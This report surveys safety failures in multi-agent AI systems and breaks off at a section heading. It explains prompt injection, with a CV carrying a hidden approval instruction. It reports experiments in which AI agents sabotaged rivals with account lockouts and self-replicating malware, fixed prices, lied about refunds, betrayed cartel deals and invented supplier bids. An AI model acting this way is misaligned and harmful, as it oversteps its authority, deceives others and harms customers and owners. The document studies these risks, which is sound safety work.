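# Safety failures in multi-agent AI systems whose agents conflict, weigh risk differently or mean harm

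## What a multi-agent system is and what counts as a safety failure in one

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by reading, writing messages and using tools. A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more agents whose outputs affect one another. An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for. Organisations already use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and some of these agents now deal with agents that have other owners. An agent that works well alone can still contribute to a harmful outcome when it acts on what other agents send it. The danger grows when those other agents serve a different owner, accept risks that the first agent's owner would refuse, or are controlled by an attacker.

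Much of the research on cooperation between AI systems leaves out these conditions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a large part of it considers only agents with identical goals. If agents in actual use often have different goals, studies that assume identical ones may understate what can go wrong between them.

### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Without the loop, the model only replies to a prompt. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it as text. A tool is any function that this software lets the model call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment.

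At each step the model works from its context, which is the text it is given. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and the model's own working notes. Memory is text that the agent stores outside the context, in a file or database. The software copies it back into the context when it seems relevant, sometimes weeks later.

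*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as one in which separately addressable participants affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The participants may all run on one model, so ten copies of a model that pass work to one another qualify, but a single agent that drafts, criticises and revises a text does not. In some systems an orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, as commercial coding assistants do when they start several worker agents on pieces of the same programming job. Any route by which one agent's output reaches another is a channel, including a shared calendar or code repository, so two agents can influence each other even if nobody meant to connect them.

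### Why data can act as an instruction

In most software, engineers can keep commands separate from the data those commands act on, a practice they learned from failures. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes one such failure in the old telephone network, where voices and switching commands travelled over the same channel, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s.

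A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview, and the model may comply, although it was only supposed to assess the CV. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Database programmers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, with queries in which the engine can never treat a user's input as a command. David C doubts that there will ever be an equivalent fix for language models.

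Developers label the parts of a context, such as the user's request or a tool's output, and train models to give some labels more authority than others. These measures lower the risk but don't eliminate it, because models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, whatever its label, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

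An agent receives messages from other agents in the same stream of text as everything else, so every channel can carry instructions as well as information. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that because one model's output becomes the next one's input, small deviations can grow along the chain until the agents fail together, even though each follows its rules. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments of their own.

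### A purchase between two assistants

Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant to buy a washing machine for at most 600 euros, with delivery by Friday. A shop runs an AI sales assistant. The two agents have different owners and have never exchanged a message.

Maria's assistant first has to find the shop's assistant. Agent2Agent, an open standard that Google launched in April 2025, lets agents discover one another and delegate tasks across companies. The shop publishes an agent card, a structured file that lists what its assistant can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Maria's assistant uses this card to decide whether to make contact, so it relies on the shop's description of its own assistant. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), cards can now carry a cryptographic signature, which helps to establish who issued the card, though the description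 may still be false.

The assistant then opens a task, the protocol's unit of work, and asks for a suitable machine. The shop's agent offers one at 580 euros with delivery on Thursday. Maria's assistant relies on the shop's agent for the price, stock and delivery date, and cannot see how it produced the answer. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the standard treats the other agent as opaque: the client sees a card, a task number, the task's states and any messages and results, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. How much Maria's assistant should trust the answer depends partly on what the shop gains from it.

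The shop's assistant got that answer by querying a stock database over the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to tools and data sources. The assistant relies on whoever maintains the database. Maria's assistant uses a search tool to read reviews of the machine. This puts strangers' text in its context alongside Maria's request, and a sentence hidden in one review could redirect the purchase.

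The shop's assistant delegates the delivery to a courier company's agent, which relies on the shop's assistant to send a genuine order and a correct address. Maria's assistant also depends on the courier's agent, though the two have no contact.

When Maria's assistant makes a payment, the shop's assistant has to rely on it in turn for the claim that Maria agreed to pay. A payment tool can pause and request confirmation. Under the current Model Context Protocol, it returns a notice that it needs input, and the agent's software repeats the call with the answer attached. A human has checked the purchase if Maria gives the answer herself, but if the software fills it in automatically, the shop depends on how well that software follows her wishes. Google Cloud and PayPal are building a separate payment authorisation layer on top of Agent2Agent so that shopping and merchant agents don't have to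 rely on messages alone. After the purchase, Maria's assistant may store a note that the shop delivers on time and rely on it next month, perhaps without any record that the claim came from the shop.

The Model Context Protocol governs how an agent uses a tool, and Agent2Agent governs how an agent hands work to another agent. The shop's assistant used both in a single order. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) released its current version on 28 July 2026 and reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a better measure of developers' interest than of how many agents are in use. Agent2Agent reached version 1.0, its first stable version, in March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still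 listed 1.0.0 as the supported version on 2 November. Both protocols regulate the form of an exchange, but neither ensures that the text in it is true or safe to obey.

### One owner or several

If the shop had run every agent in this story, it could have inspected their instructions, read their logs and switched any of them off. It has no such control over agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the rules that bind every agent in them. In the simplest case, one organisation governs the whole system. In a federated system, several organisations accept common terms, as on a marketplace, and each controls only its own agents. In an open environment, agents meet on the public internet with no common authority, and it is sensible to distrust a stranger's agent by default.

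An organisation can move between these categories without noticing. A company that builds a customer-service system for human customers nominally has a system with one owner. Once a customer sends an agent to talk to it, the system includes a member that the company neither chose nor controls. Reid and colleagues specifically warn against this misclassification and report that consumers' agents have started to appear as users of such services.

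There is little evidence on how common systems with several owners are, and the available accounts differ. Reid and colleagues consulted selected companies in mid-2026 and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside programming. Some customer-facing systems combined several components in stages, but typically one handed the query to the next, and often only one agent was active at a time. About a month later, the Agentic AI Foundation described Agent2Agent, a protocol it hosts, as running in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones, with Huawei's phone assistant handing long tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. The foundation has reason to advertise the protocol, and its announcement includes no traffic figures. The examples establish that agents with different owners already work together, but not how many do.

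### Harm as against poor performance

In this report, a safety failure is harm to an owner, to a third party or to a protected property such as privacy. Similarly, Yang and colleagues count a change in accuracy, agreement or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a protected property stated beforehand. Agents fail often, but most failures are only a nuisance. If Maria's assistant needs forty messages to buy a machine that another shop sells for ten euros less, it has performed poorly. If it charges her card without consent, it has harmed its owner. If it reveals her medical appointments while arranging a delivery slot, it has breached her privacy, even if she gets a good price. If the two assistants agree on a glowing false review in return for a discount, they harm other shoppers.

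Some cases are borderline. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request as free text, without the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, but this time it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Nobody meant harm, but the employer lost money, so this is a small safety failure. If the booking agent had sent the itinerary for approval before buying, the same error would have wasted only a minute of somebody's time. Whether an agent's mistake becomes a safety failure therefore depends largely on what safeguards apply before it takes effect.

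The distinction between failed tasks and harm also matters when interpreting statistics. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, for example because one withheld information or did not ask for clarification. These categories describe how tasks went wrong, not whether anyone was harmed, so we can infer little from the figure about the rate of harm. A separate test is needed to determine whether the interaction between agents caused a given harm or one agent would have caused it alone.

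### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. To illustrate this in a driving simulation, the researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. Either convention works when all drivers follow it, but the two models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are several generations old and the researchers deliberately trained them to follow conflicting conventions, so the results show how miscoordination can happen but don't predict how current agents would behave.

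Conflict arises when agents pursue goals that cannot all be met. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests where some alternative would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition covers war, but also minor cases such as their hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If every assistant did this, restaurants would hold tables for guests who never come and diners would struggle to book, even though each assistant had served its own user faithfully.

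Collusion is cooperation that harms those outside the agreement or that the designers did not want. One example comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. A 2020 working paper cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition. These higher margins, which drivers paid, are the evidence for collusion; no one observed an agreement. The algorithms were also much simpler than language-model agents.

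Better models will probably reduce miscoordination more than conflict or collusion. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents communicate and reason better, although split-second decisions may remain a problem. Greater ability can make the outcomes of conflict and collusion worse, because the agents become more effective at pursuing aims that clash with the desired result.

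The classification covers only agents that competently pursue their goals. Hammond and colleagues deal separately with failures that stem from incompetence or from weaknesses an attacker can exploit, so some failures involving hostile agents fall outside it. An observer may be unable to tell these kinds of failure apart. When the courier brings Maria the wrong machine at a higher price, the cause could be a garbled handover, a shop that profits from the substitution, or a stranger's hidden text that turned an assistant against its owner.

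## Cooperative, self-interested and hostile communication

Maria's wrong washing machine may have been a mistake that benefited nobody, the shop or an attacker. Communication between agents falls into the same three categories, depending on what the sender stands to gain from the receiver's choice.

Communication is cooperative when the sender and the receiver want the receiver to make the same choice. It is self-interested when their interests overlap only in part, as when a shop and a customer both want a sale but disagree about the price. It is hostile when harming the receiver serves the sender's interests. An agent's interest here means the outcome that its owner, its instructions or an attacker in control of it has set it to pursue. Interests can change with the subject, so the shop's assistant may share the customer's interest in a correct delivery address while opposing the customer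 on price.

### The same message from different senders

Suppose Maria's assistant receives the message "The 480-euro machine wears out quickly, so choose the 580-euro one." The sender could be a repair adviser whom Maria pays a fixed fee, a shop that earns more on the more expensive machine, or a fraudster whose fake shop lists only that machine and will never deliver it.

The adviser, the shop and the fraudster use identical words, and the claim about wear may be true in every case. But Maria's assistant should follow the adviser's advice, check the shop's claim against independent reviews and refuse to pay the fraudster. To choose correctly, it needs information from outside the message, such as who sent it, how the sender earns money and how earlier dealings turned out.

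Cooperative agents also send false messages, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a sender is cooperative. In *PAC-BENCH*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents with different owners a shared goal and private information that each had to protect. Two GPT-5.1 agents completed the task in 76% of 100 scenarios, but did so without breaching privacy in only 56%. In a sample that the researchers examined across models, 41% of task failures occurred because an agent invented details when it could not disclose the real ones.

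### How much a biased sender can communicate

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and carries no enforceable duty to be true. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that cheap talk works differently when interests are shared than when they are opposed. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed the cases in between, where interests partly align.

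In the standard example of their model, the sender sees a number, called the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message, and the receiver chooses an action, which is also a number. The receiver wants the action to equal the state and loses the square of any difference between them. The sender wants the action to be higher than the state by a fixed amount b, and loses the square of the distance from that target. Both know b. In the washing machine example, the state could stand for the quality of machine Maria needs, the action for the quality she buys, and b for how far above her needs the shop would like her to buy.

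Exact reports cannot last between two such parties. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add b to the truth. A receiver who expected this would subtract b, and the sender would then have reason to add more. But vaguer messages can last. Suppose the sender says "low" when the state is below some cut t and "high" when it is above. After "low", the receiver knows only that the state lies between 0 and t, so the receiver's best action is the midpoint, t/2. After "high", it is (1 + t)/2.

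The sender will keep to this rule only if it has no reason to switch messages, which means that at the cut itself both messages must be equally good. The sender's ideal action there, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the receiver's two actions:

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = ¼ + t/2

Solving for t gives t = ½ − 2b. In this equilibrium, neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone. It exists only if b is below ¼, because the cut has to be above 0. With b = 0.1, the cut is 0.3 and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At a state of exactly 0.3, the sender would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. "High" has to cover 70% of the range because, if it covered less, the sender would also say it at some states below the cut.

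Smaller conflicts allow more messages, with each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum as seven intervals at b = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) summarises the theory as predicting only babbling, or uninformative messages, when incentives diverge. In this example, that is true only once b reaches ¼. Babbling is always possible, though, because an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum, a general theorem given in lecture slides from Columbia University. The model therefore limits how much the parties can communicate but doesn't predict that they will reach that limit.

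### What it costs to believe the sender

At b = 0.1, the receiver's expected squared loss in the two-message equilibrium is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. A receiver who ignores the sender and always chooses ½ loses 1/12, or about 0.083. A naive receiver, who believes a report that the sender has inflated by b, is always wrong by 0.1 and so loses 0.01.

| Conflict (b) | Believes the inflated report | Most informative equilibrium | Ignores the sender |
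|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The naive receiver does better than the sophisticated one in the first three rows because a sender who expects to be believed has no reason to be vague. The sender can get exactly the action it wants by reporting the state plus b, which gives the receiver precise information with a constant error. The receiver loses little by believing the sender while that error is small. Once b exceeds about 0.29, believing the sender leads to a larger loss than ignoring it, and at b = 0.4 the loss is nearly twice as large.

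These figures apply when reports and actions can exceed 1. For instance, with b = 0.1 and a state of 0.95, the sender reports 1.05 and the naive receiver acts on it. If reports were capped at 1, the naive receiver's average loss at b = 0.4 would be about 0.117, still more than if it ignored the sender.

This example doesn't cover hostile senders, because even a sender with a large b wants the action to rise with the state. If the sender gains exactly what the receiver loses, every equilibrium leaves both parties as well off as babbling would, according to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Any message that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who would not send it. A naive receiver can end up worse off than under babbling. If reports must lie between 0 and 1, a hostile sender can report 0 whenever the state is above ½ and 1 whenever it is below. The receiver's expected loss is then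 7/12 (about 0.583), seven times the loss from ignoring the sender.

Suppose an agent treats every sender alike, and most senders have a bias of 0.1 but a few are hostile. Once about one sender in eight is hostile, the agent does worse by believing everyone than by ignoring everyone. The exact proportion applies only to this game, but the calculation shows how an agent could do well in tests with mildly biased partners and still suffer large losses from a hostile minority.

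The model also assumes a single exchange about a single quantity, a receiver who knows b and a sender who can lie without penalty. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also judge messages by past behaviour, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation and a reliable record among the things that can make cheap talk credible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the opposite extreme, in which a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie. Trade between agents mixes the two, since Maria's assistant can check the price in an order but not a claim about how long a machine will last. Making claims verifiable doesn't remove the conflict between sender and receiver. When *Verification Required* (2026) tested language models in both roles, a disclosure regime largely stopped one sender from fabricating, but that sender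 then revealed only the favourable attributes.

### Language models in both roles

Developers train language models to be helpful and honest, so the models may not behave like the parties in the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as senders, with biases of up to 0.12, and collected 39,569 messages. The models rarely gave vague answers. They typically reported the state plus their bias, and at a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

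Lack of ability doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. None of them adopted the equilibrium without the hint. But the receiver was a statistical program fitted to earlier messages, which could subtract the bias. Vagueness would have lowered the sender's payoff against such a receiver, so we can't infer from this result what models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

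The models' reports match the inflated reports in the table. A receiving agent would lose b² if it took these reports at face value, but nothing if it knew the bias and corrected for it. The size of the danger therefore depends on whether language models account for the sender's interest when they receive reports.

There are signs that models often fail to allow for a sender's hostile motives. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that malicious advice cut the task success of six frontier models by an average of 40.6 percentage points, although the models could usually tell harmful advice from helpful advice when asked to rate it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that models trained to be helpful and harmless attributed more benevolent and less malevolent motives to a whistleblower than humans did. For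 malevolent motives, the models' internal representations matched their low ratings, so the ratings were not just a matter of polite wording. This finding concerns judgements of a person in one kind of situation, but if it extends to other agents, models will tend to underestimate how far a sender's interests diverge from their own.

### Cooperative, greedy and sabotaging negotiators

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023; NeurIPS 2024) put cooperative, self-interested and hostile agents into the same negotiation. Six agents represented the parties to a construction project, such as the developer, the ministry that would fund it and an environmental group. They negotiated over five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options, up to a total of 100, and a minimum score it would accept. After 24 rounds of public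 messages, the developer's agent proposed a final deal. The deal succeeded if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the developer and the ministry. About 55 of the 720 deals met this condition.

The researchers changed an agent's interest through its instructions. Cooperative agents were told to accommodate others and to prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. Greedy agents were told to maximise their own score while still seeking agreement. A saboteur earned more from a failed negotiation than from any deal, and its instructions suggested isolating one party by making proposals it would oppose but others might support. Nobody told the other agents about these incentives.

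A greedy agent can propose the same exchange as a cooperative one, in the same words. In a transcript from one of the games, a greedy agent playing the environmental group noted privately that employment, the government grant and compensation for other cities did not concern it. In public, it praised everyone's efforts and offered flexibility on those issues in return for stronger environmental measures.

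The original experiments used GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated them with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. Both teams ran about 20 games per setting, and the table gives the percentage that ended in an acceptable deal.

| Agents in the game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
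| All cooperative | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Environmental group greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Developer greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Saboteur picks its own target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur has an assigned target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy developer lowered the success rate for every model, probably because the developer also made the final proposal and had a veto. GPT-4 games failed more often with a greedy developer than with a saboteur in a weaker position, so an agent's authority mattered at least as much as its intentions. The saboteur's effect on agreement did not replicate. The rules may explain part of the original drop, since no deal could satisfy the saboteur and all five other parties had to reach their minimums. In the cooperative games, a deal could succeed even if one party without a veto fell short of its minimum.

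Hostility had a more consistent effect on the scores of targeted parties. In both studies, a party scored lower when the saboteur had orders to target it. Abdelnabi and colleagues observed that such attacks worked best when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the developer and the ministry, so that the three formed a coalition against the target. A saboteur that chose its own target often made proposals that clashed with the majority, and other agents sided with the majority.

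Communication may have contributed little to these success rates. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) tested a single GPT-4o mini agent that proposed a deal without hearing from anyone. The agent succeeded in 80% to 90% of games, compared with 80% for six agents that talked. The game's description already suggested what each party wanted, and the other parties had no real vote because the software counted them as accepting any deal above their minimum. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about how agents respond to greedy or hostile messages.

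### Newer negotiation experiments

Ordinary conflicts of interest can reduce the gains from a deal even when nobody intends sabotage. In supply-chain bargaining between language models, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement. But the negotiations took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretical pair of rational negotiators. After losses from delay, the agents captured 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational pair. This is poor performance rather than a safety failure, but it shows that an owner can't judge a negotiating agent by how often it closes a deal.

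*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) redesigned the earlier game so that agents cast real votes and negotiated with the same partners 20 times in a row. One of the five parties was a saboteur that secretly wanted no agreement. In the main setting, two others were hard bargainers, told to hold out for better terms. Both types reject reasonable offers, so an agent could not tell them apart from a single rejection. A deal needed four votes to pass, and every game had at least one deal that suited all four honest parties.

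Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents agreed in only 47% of games and Grok 4.1 Fast agents in 41.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents agreed in 94.5%, so a saboteur does not always prevent agreement. Because every game included a saboteur, these figures don't measure how much sabotage reduced agreement.

The researchers then had the Gemini and Grok agents score how far they trusted each partner after every game. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments, but the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. In many failed negotiations, only the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected a workable deal. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was now decisive. With explicit guidance on how to use the scores, Grok agents' rate of agreement was up to 23 percentage points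 higher than without scores. Gemini agents gained less, although their scores were more accurate, because they often disregarded trust when they voted.

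## Conflicting objectives: agents that sabotage each other and agents that collude

Conflict and miscoordination can look the same from outside, but miscoordination would disappear if every agent learned everything the others know, including their goals and plans. Conflict would remain, because it comes from the agents' objectives.

The driving models that Hammond and colleagues trained to make way on opposite sides of the road had a coordination problem. Given information about which side the other used, either could have switched sides, and both would still have met their objectives. Maria's assistant and the shop's assistant have conflicting objectives, so they would disagree about the price of a washing machine even if each could read the other's instructions.

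Whether a failure counts as one of conflicting objectives depends on the agents' goals, not on how much damage they do. Agents with conflicting goals can do each other more harm than the conflict requires, because each misjudges what the other wants. Better information may then stop them fighting, but their goals will still conflict.

### One company, incompatible orders

Suppose a company orders one agent to rewrite its server software in Rust and another to rewrite the same software in Go. The agents share an owner and neither means harm. If they pooled their knowledge, they would discover the clash but still not know which language the company prefers, because nobody told them. Agents whose goal is to serve the company would stop and ask, so the problem is miscoordination caused by careless orders. Agents whose goal is to finish the job exactly as ordered would still have a reason to stop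 each other, so they are in conflict. The orders are the same in both cases, so the company can tell which problem it has only from how the agents behave.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested such a case after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how researchers started three copies of the same model on separate virtual machines. They told each copy to move a Python backend, the server side of an application, to a different language. The backend ran on a fourth machine, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

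Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them while protecting its own work. Agents disabled one another's user accounts and left programs running that repeatedly found and shut down a rival's processes. Some disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic says the sabotage included increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

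The researchers sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unsettled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

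That figure describes how the runs ended, so it includes runs in which the agents had attacked each other. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. A company would still have been harmed if its live service had failed in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly.

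Many truces began when agents realised that the others were following different orders rather than attacking them. The agents apologised in files or in notes attached to their code, removed the malicious programs and asked for a human to intervene. Much of the damage therefore came from misunderstanding, although the orders would have clashed anyway. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

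The set-up made sabotage easy because the agents had enough authority over the shared machine to revoke one another's access. All three agents were also copies of one model, so the results don't show how agents from different developers would treat each other.

### Whether a truce is a success

Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by comparing how well the application performed in each language, and agreed that the winner would take over the codebase. The Rust agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

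For a company that gave three careless orders, this is better than four hours of sabotage. But the agents used the contest to settle a question that the company should have decided. The company may care less about speed than about whether its own programmers know the language, and the agent that proposed judging by speed stood to gain from it. In a truce where the agents stop, repair the damage and ask a human, the company still makes the decision. Anthropic's 98% includes both kinds of truce, so we can't read it as the share of runs that ended as the company would have wished.

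If the three agents had served different companies, the losers would have given away their owners' interests without permission. Maria wouldn't want her assistant to give up her delivery date because it lost a contest that the shop's assistant had designed. But an agent that never yields would keep the turf war going. An owner can reduce both risks by saying in advance what the agent may concede and when it has to ask.

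### How rivals keep prices high

Agents with conflicting goals can compete so hard that they sabotage each other. They can also fail in the opposite way, by colluding when they ought to compete, as shops do when they agree to keep prices high.

Economists often study this in a Bertrand market, where sellers of identical goods set prices and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Suppose n sellers pay c for each unit and all charge p. They share the customers equally, so each earns an average of (p − c)/n per customer in the market. A seller who undercuts the rest by a cent earns almost p − c, nearly n times as much, until the others respond. If every seller reasons this way, the price falls to about c.

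A high price can last if the sellers meet repeatedly and punish undercutting. Suppose they respond to any cut by charging c from then on, and each seller values a profit in the next round at a fraction d of the same profit now. Keeping to the high price is worth (p − c)/n × 1/(1 − d) in total, while undercutting brings in about p − c once. The high price therefore holds if

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three sellers, d must be at least 0.67, and with eight it must be at least 0.875. Collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because each seller gets a smaller share of the profits from it.

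Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a market game where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Matched prices harm customers only if they stay above the competitive level, and they are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement because sellers who compete down to cost also end up charging the same.

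Collusion was less regular in a similar game by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three sellers with a unit cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could send one another messages. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or stayed high, at 15 or more. Sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions advised them to value long-term returns, and three of five when they also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. These samples are too small to show that the persona mattered. If three of the ten runs with long-term advice would have been collusive with or without the persona, all three would fall into the same group by chance about one time in six.

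Agents can also form alliances over things other than price. Huang and colleagues had agents A, B and C queue for one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Each started with $180 to spend and would be paid $500 after the first stage. Processing cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue, but could first move one other agent to the front.

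Without such favours, the agents would run their first stages in turn, which takes 18 hours. The two remaining cheap hours are too few for any agent's second stage. At the higher rate, that stage costs $600, which is more than any agent has, so none would finish. If A and C promote each other, their four stages fill the 20 cheap hours exactly. Both finish, and B can't afford to start.

Agent A promoted C in some of the six trials and called C an ally in its notes. It never promoted B, but this would have changed nothing because B was already next in line. When favours were free, A and C tended to finish while B failed. A fee of $80 per favour made the alliance temporary, and C no longer finished its second stage. The free alliance harmed B, but it allowed two jobs to finish where an ordinary queue would have finished none. Whether the operator should forbid it depends on whether the queue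 is meant to finish as many jobs as possible or to give everyone a turn.

### Cartels and lies in the vending-machine tests

Vending-Bench Arena is a longer test by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Each model runs a simulated vending machine at the same location as its rivals and tries to make as much money as it can over a simulated year. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried very hard to win and formed a price-fixing cartel.

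Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, across the company's vending tests, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. In Opus 4.8, Andon Labs found only price-fixing, and less of it. In one run, the model considered whether anyone would report it for colluding, concluded that the simulation allowed collusion and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they broke an agreement, the kind of punishment that keeps a cartel together.

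Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, but apparently to avoid a penalty rather than on ethical grounds. Andon Labs adds that the model often recognized that it was in a simulation. It had less reason to hold back if no real customer would pay the higher price, so the tests may exaggerate how often it would collude in a real shop.

After declining in earlier models, collusion rose again with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose collusion. It also dealt with other agents much more than Opus 4.8 did, which may partly explain the difference.

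Later that summer, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 together. The models ran simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

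Sol had an incentive to break the agreement. If customers in this Bertrand market always choose the cheapest machine and split evenly at equal prices, Sol would earn about 22 cents per customer by keeping the agreement and 64 cents by breaking it. Its proposal was both collusion against the customers and a trick on its rivals. Opus 5 nevertheless finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it made up supplier bids.

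### Rivals offered a secret tool

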